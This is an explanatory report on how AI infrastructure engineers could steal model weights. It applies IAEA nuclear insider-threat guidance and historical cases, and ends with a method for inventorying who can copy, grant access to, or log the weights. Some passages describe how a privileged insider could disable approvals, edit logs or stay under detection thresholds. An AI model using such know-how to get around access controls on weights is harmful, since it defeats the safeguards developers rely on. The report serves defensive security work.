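# Infrastructure and ML platform engineers as possible insider thieves of AI model weights

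## Active non-violent insiders and the engineers who run AI infrastructure

Companies that develop large AI models employ platform engineers, who run the computers that train a model, the storage that holds it, and the software that makes it available to customers. They seldom design the models themselves. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a full copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Platform engineers routinely handle the weights or the systems around them, so some may be in a position to take a copy. Nuclear security specialists have long planned for a similar risk from plant workers whose ordinary duties put dangerous material within reach. They call someone who abuses such a position by stealth, without force, an active non-violent insider.

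### Weights and checkpoints

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In training, a developer runs examples through the network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. The research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights, estimated that a frontier model's files run to terabytes.

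A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A large training run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail, so the training software saves the weights at intervals and restarts from the latest copy after a fault. A model's weights therefore usually exist as many files in several places, including late checkpoints that can be nearly as capable as the finished model.

Rebuilding a model from scratch takes the data, algorithms and computing power that the developer paid for. Running a stolen copy takes much less, and RAND lists only two prerequisites. The first is computing power for inference (producing answers from finished weights), which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, the layout of the network before training, which a thief might infer from the structure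 of the weights. The architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorize. Terabytes of weights have to be moved through systems that somebody administers, which is a large part of why RAND considers them easier to defend.

The developer also cannot get a stolen copy back. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take these files down, which stops many casual users, but that a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise notes that people who have downloaded a model can modify, host and share it out of the developer's sight. Theft of a closed model could be worse, because closed models are on average more capable and a thief could remove their safeguards without the legal and commercial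 pressures that restrain a legitimate company.

Few such losses are publicly documented. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A leak can happen without theft by a developer's own staff. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

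### The systems that hold the weights

Weights can't be locked away while a model is in use, so more people have to work near them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI has argued that a model has to be online to be useful, for customers or for research, and that being online exposes it. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organization runs on its own premises.

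A training cluster is a large group of machines wired together closely enough to work on one model at once. Each machine holds part of the weights in memory during the run. An Anthropic job posting for infrastructure engineers describes clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands of machines. According to another posting, the company's cluster team looks after these clusters for their whole life, from setup to automatic recovery when something breaks. A run that restarts during recovery has to load a checkpoint.

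The storage system holds the checkpoints, along with the training data and much else. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Compute*, a posting for the company's storage team, lists duties that include building systems for "cross-region data movement, replication, and recovery". Replication means keeping the same data in more than one place so that a failure at one site doesn't destroy it. Storage engineers therefore routinely copy data to other regions, and they are doing their job well when they build software that does this automatically.

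A deployment pipeline is software that packages a finished model's weights with the program that runs them, tests the package and distributes it to the servers that handle users' requests. Another Anthropic posting, *Senior Software Engineer, Infrastructure*, covers "packaging, testing, and deploying inference technology" for customers on several platforms. Each new data centre or cloud provider that serves the model needs either a copy of the weights or a protected way to access them.

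Researchers use the infrastructure that these engineers run. To study or fine-tune a model, a researcher requests a checkpoint or computing time and receives whatever the permissions allow, which in some laboratories may be a lot. RAND observed that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work on them, and that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals give full access to the weights. Researchers as a class are no safer than the engineers, but someone else grants their access, and a developer can narrow it without stopping the clusters.

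Platform engineers often work on the systems that grant access. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes AccessManager, a tool that gives OpenAI's researchers and developers limited permissions for a limited time, and that someone has to build and maintain. An older Anthropic job posting, *Software Engineer, Research Infrastructure*, lists "weight management & access controls" among the job's typical projects, along with keeping ready copies of weights for fast loading. One team may therefore influence both where the weights go and who may read them. Job postings are evidence of duties, but they don't establish that any particular engineer can open a checkpoint today.

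RAND's definition of "sensitive interactions" covers direct access to the weights, any code that can reach them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. An engineer who has never had permission to read a checkpoint but can edit permission rules or log settings therefore belongs in the same group as one who can read it. RAND also singles out staff who manage storage configuration and site reliability engineers (who keep services running) as people whose mistakes could compromise the weights.

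### The IAEA's categories of insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, provides terms for people in this position in its guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G (Rev. 1), 2020). There is some precedent for applying ideas from nuclear security to AI, since a separate RAND study examined seven US security compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, for lessons about securing AI laboratories.

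The IAEA defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. The definition covers both directors and junior staff, and the guide extends it to contractors, vendors and visiting inspectors who have only occasional access.

Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Access is permission to enter the places and computer systems their work requires, in person or remotely. Authority is permission to carry out operations as part of their duties, and sometimes to direct others to do so. Knowledge is an understanding, sometimes expert, of the facility and its protections. One advantage can make up for the lack of another. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little access to the plant but has the authority to order a delivery from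 it. An engineer who administers permissions but has no permission to access the weights is in much the same position.

The guide then sorts insiders by intent and by how far they would go. An unwitting insider intends no harm and does not know that an adversary is exploiting them, as when an employee clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. Insiders in the remaining categories act knowingly. A passive insider does no more than give information to another adversary.

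An active non-violent insider takes part, using stealth or deceit. The IAEA's examples are someone who steals nuclear material, all at once or a little at a time, and someone who helps outsiders by opening doors or disabling or ignoring alarms. At an AI developer, the equivalents would be an engineer who uses legitimate access to take a copy of the weights and an engineer who lets someone else take one.

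An active violent insider would do the same things and would also use force against people. The IAEA warns that a non-violent insider may become violent as circumstances change. The violent category matters less for weights than for a nuclear plant, because hurting a colleague does little to move terabytes through a network. It still matters somewhat where a control depends on a second person's consent, because an insider can use threats to get it.

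### Detected but not identified

For someone designing an engineer's job, the most useful part of the IAEA guide is its assumption that an active non-violent insider would probably abandon the act if there were a high probability of being identified. Such a person might accept the risk of detection but probably not the risk of identification.

Detection means that the organization learns that something has happened, such as an unusual volume of data leaving a storage system on Sunday night. Identification means that it learns who did it. If six administrators share one account, the organization can detect a transfer without identifying who made it, and each of the six knows that. If every administrator has a separate account and confirms each sensitive action with a personal hardware key, the record of the transfer includes the name of the administrator who made it.

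A control can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent anyone from copying weights. Engineers who repair storage during an outage may need to move checkpoints, and a developer that forbade all such moves would soon be unable to keep its service running. But it can ensure that nobody makes them anonymously. RAND recommends several measures at its lower security levels that help with this: a ban on shared accounts, a requirement to reauthenticate with a hardware key after a short period, and an append-only log of sensitive interactions. An engineer with the right permissions can still copy a file under these controls, but knows that the copying will be recorded under their name.

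Some platform engineers run the log, and a log cannot be relied on to identify a thief who can alter it. The people who administer the weights should therefore not control the records of their own activity. RAND's fourth security level, meant for state-sponsored attackers, adds hardware protection for the logs. Secret monitoring may help an investigator, but monitoring can deter insiders only if they know about it beforehand, so RAND recommends at its third level that companies tell employees their interactions with the weights are monitored.

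Attribution is less useful after a theft of weights than after a theft of uranium. The IAEA includes locating and recovering stolen material among the purposes of protective measures, and a plant that identifies the thief within a day may get the material back. An AI developer that identifies the thief just as quickly may find that a copy has already reached someone else. Attribution therefore protects weights almost entirely by deterring theft.

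The IAEA states the assumption as a likelihood and gives no figures or cases to support it in the paragraph where it appears. The assumption seems sound for someone who wants to keep a career, a home and a clean record, but it fails for someone who has already decided to give those up.

The clearest example is an insider who plans to flee the country. RAND cites a woman who stole trade secrets from Motorola. Authorities caught her before she boarded a plane to China, and in 2012 a US court sentenced her to four years in prison. Being identified would have mattered much less to her once she was in China. Her case also makes theft look easier to stop than it would be with model weights, which a thief can send abroad before trying to leave.

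The assumption can also fail because of the insider's motive. The IAEA's list of motives includes ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as well as money. An engineer who believes the public ought to have the model may publish it openly under their own name. One whose family is under threat may fear prison less than harm to their family, and RAND points to reporting that Russia has recruited Ukrainians as spies by threatening to kill their relatives.

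The assumption does not cover unwitting insiders, who have made no decision that anyone could deter. When an outsider uses a stolen account, the log shows the name of the innocent engineer who owns it. Personal hardware keys reduce the risk of blaming the wrong person, but investigators should still treat a name in a log as the start of an inquiry. A developer needs controls that block or delay copying of the weights, no matter who requests it.

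### The design basis threat

Nuclear operators work from a design basis threat, a written description of the adversaries, including insiders, that they design and later test their protection systems against. The IAEA recommends that state authorities define this threat from credible information and consider the attributes, motives and categories of insiders. Operators therefore know in advance which adversaries a system must stop. If the description includes one active non-violent insider with administrator's rights, a system that such a person could defeat fails, even if it keeps outsiders out.

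An AI developer could write a comparable entry in a few lines. It might describe one platform engineer, acting alone, who has valid credentials, understands the monitoring well, will not use force, and will stop if identification looks likely. A second entry could change only the last condition, supposing that the engineer plans to flee and so will continue even if identification looks likely. Controls that only identify the thief count as protection against the first engineer but not the second, so the difference between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on the insider's fear of being identified.

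Both entries describe a capability that comes with a job, whoever holds it, and accuse no one. Security designers should plan for it as engineers plan for a failed disk. A designer who starts by suspecting particular colleagues will tend to guard against the awkward ones and exempt the trusted ones, who often have the widest access. Engineers also benefit from reliable records, which can clear those who weren't involved after a theft.

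## How nuclear plants limit what one operator can divert

A nuclear plant that plans for an active non-violent insider has to prepare for both abrupt and protracted theft. In an abrupt theft, as the IAEA defines it, someone removes the target or a significant quantity of material in a single act. In a protracted theft, someone repeatedly takes small quantities, from one place or several. Guards may have only minutes to stop an abrupt theft, although the missing material is obvious. The plant has weeks or months to notice a protracted theft, but each loss may be too small for its instruments to detect.

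The related term "diversion" comes from IAEA inspections, which check that governments aren't turning civil nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines both abrupt and protracted diversion relative to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be made into a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, that amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A plant guarding against theft by its own staff has to watch for much smaller losses, since a buyer could combine material from several thefts.

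Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, describe an abrupt theft in January 1979 at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, United States. David Dale, a temporary contractor, drove away late one Friday evening with two cans of low-enriched uranium powder. Staff seem not to have noticed the loss until Monday, when the manager found an extortion letter under his office door. The letter gave the cans' serial numbers, so the manager could quickly confirm they were gone. The authorities arrested Dale that week and recovered the cans from a field three miles away.

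Loose nuclear powder can't be tracked by serial number. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) notes that nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized seems to have come from plants that process it in bulk, where insiders can more easily remove small amounts of powder or liquid unnoticed.

### Leonid Smirnov's thefts at Luch

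The Luch Scientific Production Association, in Podolsk, south of Moscow, was one such place. Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving engineer there, weighed highly enriched uranium, gave it out to research teams and kept the accounts for it. According to *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), his thefts took place between May and September 1992 and totaled about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%.

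Smirnov gave his own account in a 1996 interview with the US television series Frontline, which published it under the wrong first name, as *Yuri Smirnov*. Inflation had overtaken his salary, and he hoped to make at most $500, enough to replace an old refrigerator and stove. For three and a half months he took one or two small vials at a time, each holding about 60 grams, while his colleagues were out of the room. Investigators later put the total at 1,538 grams. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he took vials 25 to 30 times.

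The plant tracked its uranium to the gram but accepted an "irretrievable loss" of about 3%, because processing always leaves some material in spills, pipes and waste. Smirnov said that a careful worker lost less than this, which let him take about 1% a month without the theft showing in the accounts. He took about 440 grams a month, so at that rate about 44 kilograms a month would have passed through his hands. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, treats the 1% as a share of all the facility's material, which would put the stock at about 150 kilograms. On either reading, the theft was about a third of the allowed loss.

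A fixed allowance of this kind let the plant write off losses without finding out where the material had gone. Smirnov also supplied the material weights entered in the plant's records, so the plant depended on his own figures to detect the theft. Nothing else was likely to reveal it, because he worked alone, nobody searched bags at the gate, and the only radiation counters were for workers to check their own hands.

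Police caught Smirnov by accident on 9 October 1992. He was on his way to leave the uranium in a station luggage locker when he stopped at Podolsk station to greet some neighbours. The police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from a factory and detained the whole group. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says instead that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. According to PBS's *Leonid Smirnov* (2003), nobody at the plant had noticed anything missing before his arrest.

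Smirnov also told Frontline that if a colleague had voiced suspicion, he would have understood he couldn't continue. Nothing at Luch ever gave him reason to think he was likely to be identified. His account is one thief's recollection, but it fits the IAEA's assumption that a non-violent insider will probably stop when identification looks likely.

### Compartments, prior approval and locked storage

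The IAEA recommends that plants compartmentalize areas, duties, time and information, so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. Plants that follow this advice let no one person enter every room and reach every piece of equipment that a theft would require. They also split sensitive records, such as transport schedules and alarm details, into parts and control access to each part separately.

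Separation of duties would have made the most difference at Luch, where Smirnov dispensed the material, weighed it and kept the books. US rules for plants that handle large amounts of weapons-usable material, in eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987), forbid that arrangement. They require accounting staff to be independent of production staff, and each person's or unit's work to serve as a check on another's. These checks must be able to detect false records by any one employee, whatever their position, and some kinds of collusion between two people when one of them has accounting duties.

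Compartmentalizing time means limiting a person's access to certain hours, such as their own shifts. The Wilmington plant allowed only permanent staff to enter outside regular hours. Dale, who worked days, got in at about eleven at night because the guards didn't enforce the rule.

Compartments cannot rule out theft, but the IAEA claims they make it harder and make it more likely that a thief will have to step outside normal duties, which colleagues or alarms could notice. Smirnov hardly had to step outside his, because apart from pocketing a vial, he spent those months doing his job.

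The IAEA also recommends that plants authorize every movement of material in advance. A written procedure should specify who may take material from a vault, when, and how the plant approves and records the removal. Operations staff can then agree a daily or weekly schedule. Staff should question any vault opening that isn't on the schedule, even if the person who opened it was authorized to enter. An insider could also use an approved shipment to remove additional material, so the IAEA recommends that measurements, document checks and tamper-indicating seals continue while a shipment is under way.

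Workers should take only the minimum they need from locked storage, and the plant should control the material between process steps. If the plant can't return material to storage outside working hours, it should add other protection until it can. This limits the size of an abrupt theft, so a laboratory that draws two kilograms for a day's work cannot lose fifty from the bench. It does much less against a protracted theft like Smirnov's, because any useful amount of material on the bench is enough for a theft of 60 grams.

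### The two-person rule

The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an inner area, where a plant keeps its most sensitive material. Its main example is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to each have an unobstructed view of the other and of the material. Each must also have the training and technical knowledge to recognize an unauthorized act or a wrong procedure, and a way to report it quickly enough for someone to intervene.

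It is easy to neglect the requirement that the second person have technical knowledge. At Luch, Smirnov used the laboratory's usual type of sample vial. A guard with no laboratory training could have watched him fill one and seen nothing unusual, whereas another engineer might have asked which sample it was for. Camp judges that a two-person rule would probably have helped detect or even prevented the thefts, which seems right provided the second person knew the work.

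Two people who have worked together for years may stop watching each other, which weakens the two-person rule. The IAEA therefore advises managers to rotate the pairs whenever possible. It also wants plants to report and investigate any attempt to get round the rule.

A two-person rule fails if both people collude. Bunn notes that many countries, including the United States, design their nuclear security mainly against a single insider. Yet he cites a study of major thefts outside the nuclear industry that found somewhat more cases with several insiders than with one. Coercion can also defeat the rule. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to act together to open its vault, but in 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and took £26 million. A two-person rule therefore makes theft harder by requiring a thief to recruit, deceive or threaten one more person, and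 how much harder depends on who that person is.

### Searches at the exit

Guards should search people, packages and vehicles as they leave an inner area. The IAEA recommends fixed or handheld radiation detectors at the boundaries, plus metal detectors at pedestrian exits, and both periodic and random searches. The searches should continue during emergency evacuations, because an insider may try to leave with the hurrying crowd.

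An exit search works regardless of a person's access permissions, so a radiation detector at the exit can catch a trusted employee who had legitimate access to uranium inside the plant and tries to carry it out.

Even occasional searches are effective against someone who has to carry material out many times. If guards at Luch had searched one departing worker in twenty at random, and every search would have found the uranium, Smirnov would have had a 95% chance of getting through on any one trip. His chance of never being searched would have fallen to about 28% over 25 trips and about 21% over 30. The same policy would have had only a 5% chance of catching a thief who took everything in one trip.

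### Material accounting

Accounting is meant to reveal losses that every other measure has missed. At the end of each period the plant measures what it has and compares the result with its books:

unaccounted material = opening inventory + receipts − removals − closing inventory

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40, ships 38 and then finds 100.5 on its premises has 1.5 kilograms unaccounted for. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this the inventory difference.

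How to interpret an inventory difference depends on the form of the material. According to a Department of Energy glossary, the difference should be zero for countable items, such as sealed cans or fuel assemblies, and anything else signals a problem. For powders and liquids, the plant should expect some difference because no scale is perfect and processing leaves residues in the equipment, so an accountant has to decide how large a difference justifies an investigation.

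Suppose a plant measures 1,000 kilograms of material with a standard error, the typical gap between the measurement and the true value, of 0.3%, or 3 kilograms. If the plant sets its alarm at three standard errors, or 9 kilograms, measurement error alone will set it off only about once in 740 inventories. But such a high threshold makes the alarm likely to miss smaller thefts. If a thief has taken exactly 9 kilograms, the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 9 kilograms as above it. A loss of 3 kilograms would trigger it about 2% of the time. The thief would have to take about 14 kilograms for the chance of an alarm to reach 95%.

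More precise measurement makes thefts much easier to detect. The US rules in the eCFR require plants to keep the standard error below 0.1% of the active inventory, which is roughly the material counted in the period's balance. In the example, the standard error would be at most 1 kilogram and the alarm threshold 3 kilograms, so a 9-kilogram loss would almost certainly trigger the alarm. Plants must investigate any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and, for highly enriched uranium, 300 grams of uranium-235. Smirnov took nearly 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, which he estimated was about 1% of what he handled, so his thefts would probably have exceeded both thresholds if someone else had done the weighing.

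Accounting is also slow, since the US rules normally require a full physical inventory only every six months. Between inventories, plants monitor each stage of processing. For the most sensitive material, their tests must have at least a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five kilograms within three working days (the rules weight the kilograms by type of material). Smirnov stole less than that in total. To find slow losses, plants must also investigate much smaller discrepancies at individual stages and look for trends across a series of results, because a run of small losses is suspicious even when no single loss is.

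### Why a file is harder to guard than uranium

The balance formula can detect theft only because stolen uranium is no longer in the plant. An engineer who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the closing inventory would match the opening one and the unaccounted amount would be zero.

The nuclear industry has faced the same difficulty with its secrets. Hobbs and Moran recount how Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch contractor, spent sixteen days in 1974 translating secret documents on uranium centrifuges at the Almelo enrichment plant in the Netherlands. He took notes, which a count of the documents could not have revealed, and carried some of the originals home. A colleague reported three times that Khan was keeping restricted information at his house, but nobody opened an official investigation. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, applied what he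 had learned to its nuclear weapons programme, and later supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

The authorities recovered Dale's cans and the uranium in Smirnov's bag, so nobody else could use the material. No such recovery was possible with the centrifuge designs, because Khan could have made many copies, and a thief could do the same with model weights.

Smirnov stole less than 6% of a significant quantity of uranium, so a bomb-maker would have needed about eighteen such thefts. A plant could therefore miss several thefts of that size without anyone getting enough uranium for a weapon. AI developers have less room for error, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights.

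Weights also give off no radiation, so a developer monitoring its network boundary has to judge by how much data is leaving, where it is going and which account is sending it. Those signs are less specific than a radiation alarm, because a storage engineer has legitimate reasons to send large files to other sites.

Engineers also do much of their work at a distance from the machines. The IAEA acknowledges that escorting, which can limit an insider's access to nuclear material, doesn't sufficiently protect computers and networks. An escort can see what a contractor picks up, but someone sitting beside an engineer sees only a line of text, which may start an operation on thousands of machines in another country.

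Physical delay has a similar weakness. Locks and tie-downs slow a thief at a plant because he has to get through them one after another. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged access to computer systems might compromise physically separate assets remotely and all at once. Delay may also fail against someone who can gain that access with existing credentials. The IAEA therefore recommends emphasizing prevention for computer systems and, even more, detection and response.

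That last preference suits a nuclear plant better than an AI developer. A plant's computers matter mostly because they help protect or control something physical, so guards may still be able to stop stolen uranium at the gate after someone has tampered with an access system. An AI developer's computers hold the weights themselves, and detecting a theft helps protect them only while the transfer is still running. A developer therefore has to put relatively more of its effort into prevention.

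### What software does better

A computer can count a file's bytes exactly and check whether two copies are identical by comparing short fingerprints calculated from their contents. A developer's record of its authorized copies should therefore balance to zero, like a store of numbered cans, with no allowance like the one that hid Smirnov's thefts. But the record covers only copies on systems the developer can inspect, and a stolen copy would be elsewhere, so the developer also has to measure what leaves those systems.

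At a nuclear plant, the accountant's main difficulty is knowing how much material is there. An AI developer can know exactly how many bytes left a storage system overnight and still be unsure whether they were a routine backup.

Software can also enforce a rule on every action that passes through it. A plant's written procedure works only if people follow it, and Dale got into Wilmington because guards didn't follow theirs. A storage system can block the copying of a checkpoint unless an approval specifies the file, its destination and the time allowed. It can also require a second person's consent, which is called multi-party authorization.

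This strength depends on who can change the software. Nuclear plants have a similar problem, and the IAEA advises them to protect the equipment that makes badges and the systems that grant access, and to test security equipment after maintenance before putting it back into service. At an AI developer, platform engineers may maintain the system that enforces the rules. If one of them can switch off the approval requirement, copy the weights and switch it on again, the requirement does not restrain platform engineers, the people it most needs to restrain.

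### Which nuclear measures carry over

| Nuclear measure | Use for weights | What a developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments for areas, duties, time and information | Carries over | Give different people the power to copy weights, approve copies and manage the logs |
| Approval before each movement | Carries over | Tie each approval to one file, one destination and a time limit |
| Minimum from locked storage | Needs a substitute | Limit the number of copies, and let programs use the weights without letting engineers read them |
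| Two-person rule | Needs a substitute | Require a second person's approval in software before the action runs |
| Exit searches and radiation detectors | Needs a substitute | Limit and monitor all data leaving the systems that hold weights |
| Material accounting | Needs a substitute | Keep a record of authorized copies and compare it with outgoing data |
| Escorts and physical delay | Little use against remote work | Keep them for people who enter the data centre |
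| Recovery of stolen material | No equivalent | Stop the copy before it leaves |

The practice of taking only the minimum from storage needs a substitute for model weights, because they can't be divided the way uranium can. A chemist can work with two kilograms and leave the rest in the vault, but a service that answers users' questions generally needs the whole model. A developer can instead reduce how many complete copies exist and how many people can read them.

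Under the two-person rule, the second person in a laboratory has an unobstructed view of the act, but an approver at an AI developer usually sees only a request and has to trust that the command will do what the request describes. The IAEA's other conditions apply with little change. An approver who can't read the command is no better able to recognize a theft than the guard watching Smirnov fill a vial, and two engineers who approve each other's requests every day need to be rotated as much as any pair at a plant.

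## Finding out which engineers can copy or move the weights

Before a developer can divide its engineers' work or require approvals, it has to know which of them could copy the weights. Tracing the weights from the machines that write the first checkpoint to the disks that eventually leave the building is more reliable than checking the permissions list on the storage system that holds the checkpoints. That list omits people who can change it, and it covers only one of several places where copies exist. At each stage, the person doing the tracing records which job roles handle the weights and what each role has the authority to do, before counting individuals.

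Job descriptions and engineering papers show roughly what such an inventory would contain. They come from several companies, so a single developer may not have all the arrangements described here.

### Following a checkpoint from training to disposal

The training job writes the first copies of the weights. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step. Each machine keeps its part of the model in memory and on a local disk, and sends a backup to another machine in case the first one fails. A complete copy of the weights is therefore spread across the training machines, so the cluster operations staff who administer them belong in the inventory.

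Engineers have to intervene often even when training is heavily automated. ByteDance's engineers deliberately stopped and restarted training jobs 9,582 times in three months, about a hundred times a day, mostly to improve the code or try a new configuration. The software also removes machines that seem faulty from a job, sometimes along with healthy neighbouring ones, and engineers may test them for days afterwards. A removed machine may still have part of the model on its disk, so the inventory should include whoever handles it next.

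Anthropic's team for this work handles machines from all the major cloud providers and from its own data centres. A team like that will have a list of machines, which is a good starting point for working out where weights might be.

ML platform engineers write the software that runs the training job and saves the checkpoints. That software has to read and write the weights, so anyone who can change it has some control over the weights.

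Checkpoints go from the cluster to longer-term storage. OpenAI's storage engineers run object stores (systems that hold very large numbers of files) in the cloud and on the company's own equipment. They also run the control planes, the software that decides where data goes and how long it stays there, and work on a layer that makes all these stores look like one. This layer lets researchers use a checkpoint without knowing where it is stored. The person compiling the inventory still needs to know, because each underlying store may have its own administrators and permissions.

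Replicating weights between sites creates more copies to inventory. Meta now places a regional storage system next to the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, in every region where it runs AI work (Meta, 2026). It also uses spare memory on the GPU machines as a cache, a temporary store for data that many programs read at once, such as model weights. This cache serves about 80% of reads. An inventory of only the storage team's systems would miss the copies in the GPU machines' memory.

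Copies may also go to another company. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a coding model for the software tool Cursor. During one phase, the model's developer uploaded new weights to a shared cloud storage folder after every training step. An outside company, Fireworks AI, ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe, which downloaded the updates. The model has about a trillion weights, but each update was only a few gigabytes because it contained only what had changed. Each cluster rebuilt the full model from the series of updates. The inventory should therefore list update files as weights and include the outside company's staff who administer the receiving clusters.

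A checkpoint usually needs conversion before anyone can use it for something else, because the training software has divided it among a particular number of machines. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, counted 34,794 occasions in six months when ByteDance's staff and customers needed a checkpoint in a new layout:

- 1,870 to resume initial training
- 13,080 to begin a later stage of training
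- 19,844 to evaluate a model

Under the company's older method, a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new copy. Each new copy worked with only one layout, so the copies accumulated. The newer software rearranges the weights while loading them, which saves time and leaves fewer copies to guard.

The next place to look is the release registry, which records which version of a model the developer has approved for use and where its files are. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a nearly ideal one. Poolside, which makes coding models, can trace every checkpoint, evaluation and deployment back to the training run that produced it. A developer with records like these already has much of its list of copies, at least of those that staff made with the official tools. Poolside can also put a successful change into production by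 altering one configuration setting. A developer that works this way needs to record who can edit settings as carefully as who can open files.

Release engineers deploy the approved model to the inference machines that serve users. The role in Anthropic's *Staff + Senior Software Engineer, Inference* (2026) includes building and operating the pipelines that release new models across several cloud platforms and regions. Each platform has its own administrators, some of whom work for the cloud provider.

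Backups and retired disks may also contain the weights. Anthropic's *Staff Engineer, Datacenter Server Lifecycle* makes one engineer responsible for servers from installation to decommissioning, including secure "end-of-life handling". Anthropic's *Data Center Hardware Operations Lead* covers all physical operations, including moving equipment. In a rented data centre, the landlord's or cloud provider's staff may do some of this work. Someone at the developer should know who removes a failed disk, who confirms that nobody can recover its contents, and who can restore an old backup.

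### The jobs that control access

Some engineers never need to handle a checkpoint but build the systems that protect it at every stage. The duties in OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* include refining the access policies for model weights and automating the issue and replacement of credentials (the passwords, keys and certificates that prove who someone is). The posting places the job under IT, so an inventory limited to the research and infrastructure departments could miss it.

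OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers management of the encryption keys that make stored files readable, the proxies that handle network traffic entering or leaving, and software for detecting risks. One team builds all three, but an individual engineer may work on only one, so the inventory should record who works on which. A related posting, OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, lists insider threats among the dangers the engineer must defend against. Any developer has to rely on insiders to build its defences against insiders, so the security team needs its own rows in the table.

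### Five powers to record for each job

For each job, the inventory should record whether the person can:

- read the weights
- copy or move them
- grant access to them, to anyone including themselves
- change the code or settings that enforce limits
- alter the records of what happened

The table gives a plausible starting point, inferred from the duties above. "Yes" means the work normally requires the power, "possibly" means whether it does depends on how the developer set up its systems, and "no" means the work doesn't require it. A developer should replace every entry with what its own systems permit.

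| Job | Read | Copy or move | Grant access | Change limits | Alter records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster operations | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Storage | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| ML platform | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Release engineering | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Identity and key management | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
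| Networking | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Logging | No | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Cloud provider or data centre staff | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |

Someone who can read, copy or move the weights has direct access. The other three powers give indirect access, and they matter as much because someone with one of them may be able to gain direct access or remove the controls that limit it. For example, an identity engineer might add a name to the permissions list, and a storage engineer might change the program that enforces the list.

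An engineer who can both copy the weights and edit the logs has less reason to fear being identified, though editing the logs does not itself copy the weights.

Indirect access usually takes at least one extra step, which a colleague may have to approve or may notice. For each power, the inventory should therefore record whether the person can use it alone, and whether they hold the permission all the time (standing access) or must request it for each task. People who can gain a power only through emergency access, which skips the normal approval during an outage, still count as holding it.

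An engineer may also hold the powers of more than one job. Using a stolen encrypted checkpoint requires both the files, which a storage engineer can copy, and the key, which a key administrator has access to. Someone who belongs to both teams, or who moved from one to the other and kept the old permissions, can get both. A table of jobs can't show this, so the developer needs a second version with a row for each person.

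### From 25 people to 70

Suppose a developer keeps its best model's weights in one encrypted storage system, and the permissions list names 25 people who can read them. The company would probably say that 25 employees have access. The person compiling the inventory then asks who can edit the list, who can deploy code to the storage service, and who can administer the encryption keys.

These groups overlap, so adding up their sizes would count some people twice. Going through one group at a time and adding only new names avoids this.

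| Group | People in the group | Already counted | New names | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the weights | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Can edit the permissions list | 14 | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| Can deploy code to the storage service | 32 | 8 | 24 | 59 |
| Can administer the encryption keys | 15 | 4 | 11 | 70 |

The four groups have 86 members in total. Removing the 16 repeats leaves 70 people, 45 of whom are not on the permissions list.

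The larger number changes what the developer should do next. Suppose that 9 of the 25 readers also hold one of the other powers and the remaining 16 do not. Withdrawing read access from all 25 would remove only those 16 from the total, leaving 54 people with some power over the weights. Shortening the list of readers is worthwhile, but most of this developer's exposure comes from the other powers.

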